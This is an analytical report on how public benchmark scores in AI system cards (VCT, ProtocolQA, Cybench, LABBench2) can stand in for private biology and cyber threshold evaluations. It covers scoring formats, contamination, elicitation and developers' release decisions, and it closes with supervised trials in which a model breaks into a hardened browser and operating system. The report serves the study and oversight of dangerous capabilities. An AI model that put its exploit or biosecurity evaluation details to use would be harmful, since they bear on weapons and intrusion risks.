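# Public benchmark scores in AI system cards as a guide to private safety evaluations

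## What system cards disclose, and the argument from public scores to private ones

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests, decisions about risk and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes itself as a detailed report of the company's work to understand and reduce the models' safety risks before deployment. Cards also cover many other topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages and has chapters on honesty, coding and model welfare.

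The chapters on biology and computer security report scores from public tests, which other laboratories and independent testers can also run, and from private tests, which nobody outside the developer and its contractors has seen. An outsider, such as a regulator or a researcher at another laboratory, may want a private test score for a model whose developer has published none. The public scores are the obvious substitute, but using them that way requires several steps of inference.

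### From a test result to a release decision

Many developers have a safety framework, a standing document that sets out in advance which abilities would call for stronger safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The central term in these frameworks is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards.

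OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. A High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

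No developer can directly test whether a model has reached the High level in biology, since that would mean watching novices try to make a weapon. Developers instead use threshold evaluations, which test related skills, to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests are, so the scores alone don't determine its finding. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper study, for example by outside experts or in a laboratory. If the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections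 and how well they work. The panel then recommends for or against deployment, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on four tests for the High threshold in biology. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026.

| Test | Where the questions come from | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
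|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108 questions) | OpenAI's adaptation of a set by the research organisation FutureHouse | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, unpublished | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
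| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | OpenAI, from laboratory procedures not available online | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Three of the thresholds are roughly the score that only the top fifth of human experts exceeded. The threshold for the tacit knowledge test is the score obtained by giving the experts' most common answer to each question. In the last column, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound, because a model trained to decline dangerous questions may still know the answers. Counted this way, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but it would have missed the one for tacit knowledge if refusals had not counted as successes.

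OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High, and said that laboratory studies might still change this conclusion. Astra stayed below every indicative threshold on four further tests for the Critical threshold, so the company kept its High safeguards for biology and applied nothing stricter.

In cybersecurity, the same process led to a Critical finding, OpenAI's first. The evidence came from four public benchmarks, two internal ones, supervised attempts to break into hardened software, and tests by an outside firm, Irregular. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, and it planned to limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities at launch.

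Anthropic has a similar system with different names. A model reaches its CB-1 threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and gave the general-access version the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. CB-1 and OpenAI's High are worded similarly, but each company uses its own tests to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

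A finding that a model has reached a threshold can also be weaker than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Showing that a model does give such help is a stronger result, and a reader cannot tell from the safeguards alone which result the developer had.

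### Public benchmarks and private evaluations

A public benchmark is a test with a published design that parties other than one developer can run, even if its owner gives the questions only to vetted users. ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test are examples. In a private evaluation, only the developer or its contractor knows the questions and, often, how the answers are graded. One example is the set of 60 tacit knowledge questions that OpenAI gave Astra.

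Developers have several reasons to keep a test private, and the one they mention most readily when describing their own tests is contamination. If a test's questions, answers or close equivalents are in a model's training data, the model may recall what it was supposed to work out. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI then built an internal version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, citing contamination.

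Developers also withhold test details because the content can be hazardous. A question that measures whether a model can help with a dangerous step may have to describe that step. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, consists of 22 challenges built on software weaknesses, all but one of them previously unknown. OpenAI withheld the names of the affected software while it was reporting the weaknesses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of hazardous capabilities, accepts that developers must sometimes leave out sensitive details. It recommends that they show those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the card.

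Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to redact or summarise what it discloses "to protect intellectual property or safety". Some internal tests are themselves made from company property. One test that OpenAI ran on Astra uses 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, and in another the model has to write efficient code for OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI probably could not publish either in full without showing rivals how it works. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a redaction was made for safety or for business.

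The distinction between public and private tests is also less clear than the definitions suggest. OpenAI modeled its internal ExploitBench on a public test, and it turned ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. McCaslin and colleagues complain that model reports often present privately developed tests with little documentation, and that some developers significantly change published benchmarks without clearly explaining how.

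### Three kinds of non-disclosure

People who call a model's dangerous abilities "undisclosed" may mean any of three things, and outsiders have different evidence in each case.

Safety frameworks leave room for a developer to release a model without reporting a threshold evaluation for it. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally, as well as smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. But if OpenAI derives a model from one that it has already judged to be below its High capability threshold, it says that the new model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Independent testers can still run public benchmarks on a released model, so it may have public scores even if its developer published nothing.

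When a model is withheld from release or used only inside the company, independent testers cannot reach it unless the developer lets them, so any public score has to come from the developer or from testers it has chosen. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public. Anthropic, for example, made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7, with access only for a small group of cybersecurity partners. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report on the risks of internal use, but Delaney and colleagues note that the laws leave companies much discretion over what goes into those reports.

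Developers decide separately whether to release a model and whether to publish its test results. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release but published its *System Card* (2026) on the day it announced the model. OpenAI disclosed its conclusion about Astra before the test scores were public. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The announcement contained no test scores. The ExploitBench result followed on September 1 and the full card on September 3.

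The Astra card reports that the model solved 10 of the 22 Sandbox Bench challenges and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one, but the test is not public. Readers therefore cannot run another company's model on the same challenges or check whether the 22 are a fair sample. McCaslin and colleagues point out that even a very detailed report may not allow outsiders to replicate every result, because the developer may have used private versions of the model, the test, or the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps). Outsiders still try to check such results from public evidence, as MCNAIR did in its published assessment of Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

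A model is "undisclosed" if its developer has published no threshold evaluation result for it, whether or not the model is on sale. Astra is a disclosed model because its developer has published at least one such result, although parts of its testing remain hidden. Outsiders have to reason from disclosed models because only they have both a public score and a private score on record.

A developer may have run its private tests on an undisclosed model without publishing the results, or it may never have run them. If the private test belongs to a different company, the outsider is estimating what the model would score if that company tested it. The reasoning is the same in all these cases, but the estimate can be checked later only if a result exists and is released.

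### The argument in five premises

Suppose one model has both a public and a private score, and another has only a public score. The following argument uses the first model's scores to estimate the second model's private score.

1. The two cards report scores on the same public test.
2. The developers ran that test under comparable elicitation and on comparable versions of their models.
3. The test still separates strong models from one another.
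4. A model's score on the public test predicts its result on the private test.
5. The predicted private result bears on the capability threshold.

In premise 2, "elicitation" means everything a tester does to draw out a model's best performance, including prompts, tools, reasoning effort and the number of attempts. The model version matters because a developer may test a "helpful-only" version, which has no refusal training, and then sell a version that declines many of the same questions. If the undisclosed model has no card, an independent tester's report can supply its public score, and premises 1 and 2 then apply to that report.

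Premises 1 to 3 together allow an outsider to put both models on one public scale. Premise 4 links that scale to a private test, and premise 5 links the private test to the ability that the developer's framework is about. If all five hold, the outsider can estimate how the undisclosed model would do on the private test and judge whether it would show the same warning sign that led the other developer to strengthen its safeguards.

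The conclusion is about what a model can do. Readers cannot infer from it what the undisclosed model's developer decided, since that decision also rests on other evidence, or how risky the model is in use, which also depends on its safeguards and who uses it. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Anthropic offers them to different customers with different safeguards.

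The argument also depends on all five of its premises, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only about 59% of the time.

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a system card for a model called Heron, which scores 60% on a public test of 200 questions about laboratory procedures and 70% on a private test of 50 questions. The private score exceeds that test's indicative threshold of 65%, so the developer applies stronger safeguards. Another company releases a model called Plover and reports only a score of 62% on the public test.

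Suppose all five premises hold. Both companies used the same 200 questions and the same scoring (premise 1), and both allowed one attempt without web access and tested versions that do not refuse (premise 2). Other strong models have scored from 40% to 85% on the public test, and their order stays much the same when testers repeat it (premise 3). Among models with both scores on record, those that scored about 60% on the public test scored between 67% and 73% on the private one (premise 4). A private score above 65% is a sign that a model could help a novice (premise 5). Plover would then probably score around 70% on the private test, and anyone who thinks Heron's result called for stronger safeguards has the same reason to think so about Plover.

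Suppose that Plover had scored 45% on the public test, and that Heron were the only model with both scores on record. The outsider could infer that Plover would do worse than Heron on the private test, but not whether it would fall below the 65% threshold. If private scores drop one point for every point lost on the public test, Plover would get 55%, which is below the threshold. If they drop one point for every five, it would get 67%, which is above it. To estimate the gap between the two models' private scores, the outsider would need several reference models spread over a range of scores.

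## What the four public tests ask and how they are scored

System cards report scores on public tests such as LAB-Bench, its ProtocolQA family, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and Cybench. The first three ask questions about laboratory biology, and Cybench is a set of hacking exercises. A score of 60% means something different on each test because guessing yields a higher score on some than on others, and the human baselines come from different people working under different rules.

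### LAB-Bench and ProtocolQA

FutureHouse released LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) in July 2024. Most science tests at the time measured what a model knew, but FutureHouse wanted to measure whether models could do research tasks, such as extracting a result from a paper or reading a figure (Rodriques, 2024). The full test has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight families. FutureHouse chose multiple choice because it did not think models could reliably grade free-text answers for most of the families.

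The public question counts below come from the *LAB-Bench* page of Inspect Evals, an open library of test code. The last column gives the matching families in *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the test's successor.

| Family | What the model has to do | Public questions | Successor (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Answer from the full text of a research paper | 199 | LitQA3 (168) |
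| SuppQA | Find information in a paper's supplementary files | 82 | SuppQA2 (125) |
| FigQA | Interpret a scientific figure | 181 | FigQA2 (303) |
| TableQA | Interpret a table | 244 | TableQA2 (300) |
| DbQA | Look up entries in biological databases | 520 | DbQA2 (86) |
| SeqQA | Work with DNA and protein sequences | 600 | SeqQA2 (400) |
| ProtocolQA | Troubleshoot a faulty laboratory procedure | 108 | ProtocolQA2 (125) |
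| Cloning Scenarios | Reason through multi-step work with DNA | 33 | CloningQA (14) |

ProtocolQA is the family that matters most for biological safety testing, since troubleshooting is where a beginner would most need help. The question writers altered laboratory procedures to introduce an error, and the model has to choose the answer that corrects it. Astra took OpenAI's open-ended version, so its scores can't be compared directly with scores on the original.

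Every LAB-Bench question includes an "insufficient information" option, which lets a model decline to answer, so there are three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right, coverage is the share it answers, and precision is the share of its answers that are right. If a model answers 60 of the 108 ProtocolQA questions and gets 45 right, its coverage is 56%, its precision is 75% and its accuracy is 42%. A reader who compared one developer's precision with another's accuracy could therefore misjudge the difference between their models by more than 30 percentage points.

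For the human baseline, FutureHouse let its testers use any tool except AI chatbots. The models had no tools, which Rodriques gives as one reason they did so badly in the four families that require searching or specialised software (DbQA, SeqQA, LitQA2 and SuppQA). In 2024 every model scored far below the humans in every family, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them on TableQA, and only on precision. On FigQA, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance. Those results are now out of date. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached 78% on ProtocolQA, against an average of 79% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

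Rodriques considered human-level performance across LAB-Bench necessary but not sufficient for a useful scientific assistant. He also warned that a model can beat chance by ruling out unlikely options without being able to work out the answer, and recommended checking multiple-choice results by hand in an open-answer format.

He was more confident about the Cloning Scenarios, which number 41 in the full set. He thought high accuracy on them would probably be enough to show that a model could help molecular biologists. But each question takes a trained biologist at least ten minutes, and the human testers often didn't think the questions were worth the time, so he conceded that the human baseline might be unreasonably low. Laurent and colleagues report that models have since passed that baseline, and they repeat the caveat. Passing it is therefore only weak evidence that models are better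 than humans at these questions.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT is the "virology troubleshooting" test in the Astra card. SecureBio built it with the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, and published it in April 2025. It is meant to test the practical knowledge that virologists pick up from colleagues and from their own failed experiments. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists, with almost six years of graduate-level research experience on average, submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. SecureBio then discarded the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, including 221 with an image.

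Each question describes an experiment, and the model has to say what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio can run the test with open-ended answers or with answer options. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the version with options, which also produced the expert baseline. In that version, each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. This multiple-response format is much harder than ordinary multiple choice on the same subject.

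An invented example shows why. A baker uses old yeast, leaves the dough to rise for 20 minutes in a cold kitchen and bakes it at 140 °C. The loaf comes out dense and pale. Which of these statements are true?

- A. The old yeast may have produced too little gas.
- B. The dough needed longer to rise in a cold kitchen.
- C. A hotter oven would have browned the crust more.
- D. A cooler oven would have browned the crust more.
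- E. Yeast works faster in cold dough than in warm dough.

The right answer is A, B and C. Someone who picks only A and B gets no credit, the same as someone who picks only D. Each of the five statements can be selected or left out, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible answers. A guesser therefore has a one in 32 chance of being right, or about 3%, compared with one in five on a single-choice question with five options.

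Partial knowledge also gives a lower chance of a correct answer on the multiple-response question. A person who can rule out D and E but knows nothing about the other options would have a one in three chance on a single-choice question. On the multiple-response question, eight combinations of A, B and C remain, so the chance is one in eight.

A question with *n* statements has a chance score of 1/*n* if it is single choice and 1/2ⁿ if it is multiple response. The last column below gives the multiple-response score of someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, if the errors are independent.

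| Statements | Guessing, single choice | Guessing, multiple response | 80% right on each statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 6.3% | 41% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.1% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 11% |

Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on VCT, but a question counts as correct only if the test-taker judges every statement in it correctly. SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to their claimed areas of expertise. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, their average score would correspond to judging about 74% of individual statements correctly, and a score of 61% would correspond to about 91%. These conversions are rough, because questions vary in length and errors tend to occur together, but they show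 that a 39-point gap on VCT can reflect a much smaller gap in accuracy on individual statements.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues also gave 60 of the VCT questions to novices, most of them graduates in subjects such as English, psychology and film. With ordinary web search and up to 90 minutes per question, the novices scored 5.1%. That is within the range expected from guessing, which suggests that SecureBio removed the questions that a search engine can answer. Novices who could also use language models scored 27.7%, above the expert average.

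Of the models that SecureBio tested for the 2025 launch, o3 scored highest, at 43.8%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. o3's score is not quite comparable with the experts' 22.1%, because o3 answered the whole test and each expert answered only a tailored part of it. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert was given, and o3 beat 94% of the experts.

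The reason may lie partly in how SecureBio set the correct answers. Each answer is what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio suspects that models do well because their training data contain the views of very many specialists. An expert who disagrees with the consensus loses the point, even with a good reason. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which several models' answers consistently differed from the official one, and it asked how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

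SecureBio says that VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is. The test covers standard techniques that laboratories use every day for beneficial research, and SecureBio left out a small amount of material that it judged too dangerous. A VCT score also does not show whether a model's advice improves laboratory results, a question SecureBio left to follow-up studies. A commentary in AI Frontiers goes further and treats the test as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability, whatever the user's intentions. That seems fair for written advice, but a question-and-answer test can offer only indirect evidence about hands-on work.

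### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag contests held between 2022 and 2024. In such a contest, teams find and exploit weaknesses in deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The four contests were at a professional level, unlike the school and university contests used in earlier open tests. The tasks have no answer options and cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous group.

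The model works as an agent. It receives a task description and some files, then runs commands on a Linux machine, reading each output before choosing the next command. The task ends when the model submits an answer or reaches its limit, which was 15 rounds in the main 2024 runs. A program then compares the answer with the flag and awards one point or none. Guessing a flag is practically impossible, so the chance score is about zero. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points.

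Because many tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, the researchers also divided each task into steps, each with its own question. This gives three scores: the share of flags found without help, the share found when the model works through the steps first, and the average share of steps answered correctly. Of the eight models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the most flags without help (17.5%), GPT-4o found the most with guidance (also 17.5%), and OpenAI's o1-preview answered the most steps correctly (46.8%). To compare two models on Cybench, an outsider has to know which of the three scores each card reports.

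The original ranking also depended on the set-up. In the main runs, each model had one attempt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet captured 17.5% of flags unaided, against 12.5% for GPT-4o. With three attempts each, they tied at 17.5%. With a different scaffold that gave them fuller control of a terminal, Claude rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 10%.

The human comparison for these scores is first solve time, the time the fastest team in the original contest needed for a task, since no human percentage is available. It ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, no model solved a task without help if the fastest team had needed more than 11 minutes, while at least one attempt succeeded on 73% of the other tasks. First solve time thus tracked difficulty for models quite well. But it reflects only the fastest team, which may be far better than a typical professional, and times from different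 contests are hard to compare because different teams took part.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses on their own. They argue that well-chosen contest tasks are good proxies for real hacking, but acknowledge that a contest task usually exercises one skill in a self-contained setting, whereas a real attack may require chaining several weaknesses together. A high Cybench score therefore does not show how well a model would do against a defended company network.

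### LABBench2 and VCT-v2

By 2026, models were scoring close to the maximum, or above the human baseline, in several LAB-Bench families. In February, Edison Scientific, which shares several researchers with FutureHouse, announced a replacement, *LABBench2*. Laurent (2026) named greater difficulty as one of its goals and listed 1,892 tasks; the later paper lists 1,912. The total somewhat overstates the variety, since FigQA2 consists of 101 questions in three forms. The model receives the figure in one form, receives the whole paper in another, and has to find the paper in the third.

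LABBench2 drops multiple choice. Models write their own answers, and another language model or a checking program grades them, so scores now depend on the grader as well. The benchmark also adds question families on patents, clinical trials and the reasons why experts excluded a study from a review. ProtocolQA2 uses longer and more complex procedures, some of them unpublished. A domain expert introduces one error that would clearly spoil the result, then describes a failed outcome, and the model has to name the error. With no options listed, the model can't find the answer by elimination, which was Rodriques's worry.

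Laurent and colleagues found that LABBench2 scores were 26 to 46 percentage points lower than LAB-Bench scores in matching families. This difference is too large to treat ProtocolQA and ProtocolQA2 scores as points on one scale. They attribute the gap to open answers and more realistic tasks, and add that LABBench2 still simplifies research because it involves no physical laboratory work, unclear goals or projects that last for weeks.

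Tools make a large difference on the new test. On the leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, GPT-5.2 averages 34.5% without tools and 60.9% with web search, code execution and a high reasoning setting. It ranks fourth of five models without tools and first with them. The best score on ProtocolQA2 is 61.6%, by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page lists the last update as March 2026, so these figures describe models that are now several generations old and don't show how much room the strongest current models have to improve on the test.

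VCT also has a successor, VCT-v2, which SecureBio calls an updated and "more shortcut-resistant" version of the test. A shortcut is something about a question that lets a model find the answer without the knowledge the question should measure. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% on both versions for OpenAI's newest flagship model, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. These scores are refusal-corrected, meaning that SecureBio left out the questions the model declined to answer.

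If GPT-6.2 Astra had relied heavily on shortcuts in the original VCT, its score should have dropped on VCT-v2. It did not, which is mildly reassuring about the old scores, provided that the new questions are otherwise about as hard. VCT-v2 also left this model no more room to improve its score than the original did. The model's scores on both versions are nearly three times the expert average. SecureBio reported that an earlier OpenAI model with a score of 52.0% had already outscored every expert who took VCT.

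### Who can rerun the tests

Cybench is the most open of the four. Zhang and colleagues published all the tasks and code, so anyone with access to a model and some technical skill can run the benchmark and check a score. They also added a script to each task that solves it, to prove that the task works, and the contest organisers had already released detailed write-ups. The solutions are therefore also available to anyone collecting training data.

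FutureHouse released 80% of LAB-Bench for download and withheld 20%. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the withheld ones, it has probably seen the public ones in training. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because they have only the public questions. The public part of ProtocolQA has 108 questions; if FutureHouse withheld a fifth of every question family, the full set has about 135. Some of the public questions have already been posted in full on the web, where a few participants in the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues came across them.

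VCT is public only in a limited sense. SecureBio has described the test's design and published results, but the questions are not available for download, and novices who worked on them had to agree not to share them. Developers such as OpenAI can run the test, but researchers without access have to rely on figures from a developer or SecureBio. This makes SecureBio the main check on what developers report. It publishes a dashboard with scores for models from nine companies and runs every model in an identical configuration. For comparing two released models, these scores may be more useful to an outsider than rerunning the test themselves.

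LABBench2 comes with downloadable tasks and the code to run them, so outsiders can rerun it. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* lists June 2026 results for GPT-5.2 on six parts of the test, all within one standard error of the figures in the original paper. On ProtocolQA2, for instance, the rerun gave 44.7% and the paper 41.6%, with a standard error of 4.5 points. On the cloning tasks both scores were 28.6%, but that is four correct answers out of 14, and the model had declined about 40% of the questions on biosecurity grounds.

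## How developers set public scores beside internal results

Developers use some public scores as evidence in decisions about capability thresholds and report others only to give readers context. The same is true of private scores, so an outsider who correctly predicts a private result may still learn nothing about those decisions.

OpenAI now uses headings to separate the tests that inform its threshold assessments from informational ones. The biology chapter of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has a section on tests used to assess the High threshold, another on tests used to assess the Critical threshold, and a third headed "Additional informational assessments". The cyber chapter also separates the tests that inform the Critical assessment from the informational ones. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card by Mowshowitz (2026), OpenAI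 concluded that both models in the card, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three private biology tests that the company calls exploratory. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The answers come from 21 results that seven academics have not yet made public. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new prediction methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately. In the third test, built by Sequitur Research, the model plans and runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work. OpenAI says it has no indicative threshold for this test yet, so even a perfect forecast of the score would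 not show whether the model had reached a level of concern.

The table below lists the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic put forward in their autumn 2026 cards.

| Model and area | Public tests | Private tests | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, biology, High | VCT, ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, TroubleshootingBench | Each has an indicative threshold |
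| GPT-6 Astra, biology, Critical | None | Four tests of predicting laboratory results | Each has a preliminary indicative threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber, Critical | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench | Sandbox Bench, internal ExploitBench, expert-supervised trials, Irregular's test suites | OpenAI weighs them together and states no pass mark |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biology | None in this group | Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench, Sequitur's simulated laboratory | Exploratory |
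| Claude Mythos 5.1, cyber | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 tests | Evidence of overall cyber ability |

In the summary of its card, Anthropic names the four cyber tests in the last row and says that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds its predecessor across the company's internal cyber tests. It released the next pair of models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. Their card, whose order Mowshowitz (2026) follows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covers biology in the chapter on evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, and cyber in a separate chapter. This suggests that cyber scores have no formal part in Anthropic's threshold findings. They probably still affect who can use the model, since Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's cyber and biology safeguards make its general release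 possible.

The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. An outsider who compares findings from before and after that update may be comparing results judged against different thresholds.

### OpenAI's biology tests for High and Critical

OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning hands-on laboratory work, particularly the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting that people acquire through practice. Its four tests for the High threshold therefore all concern troubleshooting or tacit knowledge.

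For three of the evaluations, OpenAI based the indicative threshold on the scores of a small group of experts. The VCT group had 36 virologists. The 78th percentile of their scores was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as an estimate of the 80th percentile. It used 19 scientists with PhDs for ProtocolQA Open-Ended and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. The 80th percentile of 12 scores depends on two or three people, so a different group of 12 could easily have moved that threshold by several points.

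ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench are useful for comparing public and private results because in both, the model writes a short answer explaining how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA uses well-known published procedures with glaring errors. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and made three questions from each, with subtler errors than those in ProtocolQA.

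GPT-6 Astra scored about seven points lower on the published procedures than on the unpublished ones, though a reader might expect the opposite. It missed the threshold for ProtocolQA but passed the one for TroubleshootingBench. An outsider who knew only the ProtocolQA result would have been wrong to assume that the model would also miss the threshold on the similar private test, while the VCT result would have led to the right guess.

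OpenAI uses a different kind of test for the Critical threshold. It expects the obstacles at that level to include coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens, so it tests related skills by asking the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments.

| What the model predicts | Source of the data | Measure | Preliminary threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
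| Packaging of viral-vector variants | Dyno Therapeutics | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 | – |
| Function of variants of SHP2, a human protein | Velocity Bio, unpublished | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cell entry by coronaviruses | Academic collaborator, unpublished | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Mutations in a virus that infects bacteria and in its host's DNA | Existing experiment, unpublished | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

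A rank correlation of 1 means the model put all the variants in the right order, and an R² of 1 means its predictions matched the measurements exactly. The negative log-likelihood in the last row is a penalty for giving a low probability to mutations that later appeared. For comparison, ESM-2, an openly available protein model, scores 0.288 on the first test.

OpenAI used unpublished measurements to avoid contamination and because a real measurement is a more reliable standard than another model's prediction. One of the tests that OpenAI is retiring graded the model's designs with other models, which might themselves be wrong. Although the measurements were unpublished, other researchers have studied SHP2 extensively, so OpenAI gave the model the measurements for about half of the variants, including the well-studied ones, and scored it on the rest.

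The thresholds are less firm than the data. OpenAI writes that setting one is difficult for each of the three new tests. To set them, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the last test it also used a statistical baseline from the experiment. It expects to change the methods and the thresholds.

OpenAI uses these tests mainly to rule out the Critical level. Predicting the effect of a single change to SHP2 is a narrower problem than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably can't do the harder task. But a low score may also mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound and says that other prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more.

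These four tests matter most to outsiders because a High finding no longer distinguishes OpenAI's flagship models. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology in 2025 and has reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The open question is whether the next flagship is Critical, and the GPT-6 Astra card has no public test for that which an outsider could run on another company's model.

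### The cyber evidence

Companies' public tests overlap more in cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym in cards published in the first days of September 2026. This satisfies the first premise of the argument, that two cards report the same public test. But OpenAI seems to have relied less on public tests than on its private trials when making its decision.

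Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. None of the four public benchmarks directly tests either ability. ExploitBench and ExploitGym start from known flaws, SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws that its makers have already validated, and SRE-Bench measures how well a model can work out what a program does without its source code.

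The trials that OpenAI's experts supervised come closer to the definition. The experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer it. In one trial, Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, which Astra needed another 12 hours to break into. In the other trial, it gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

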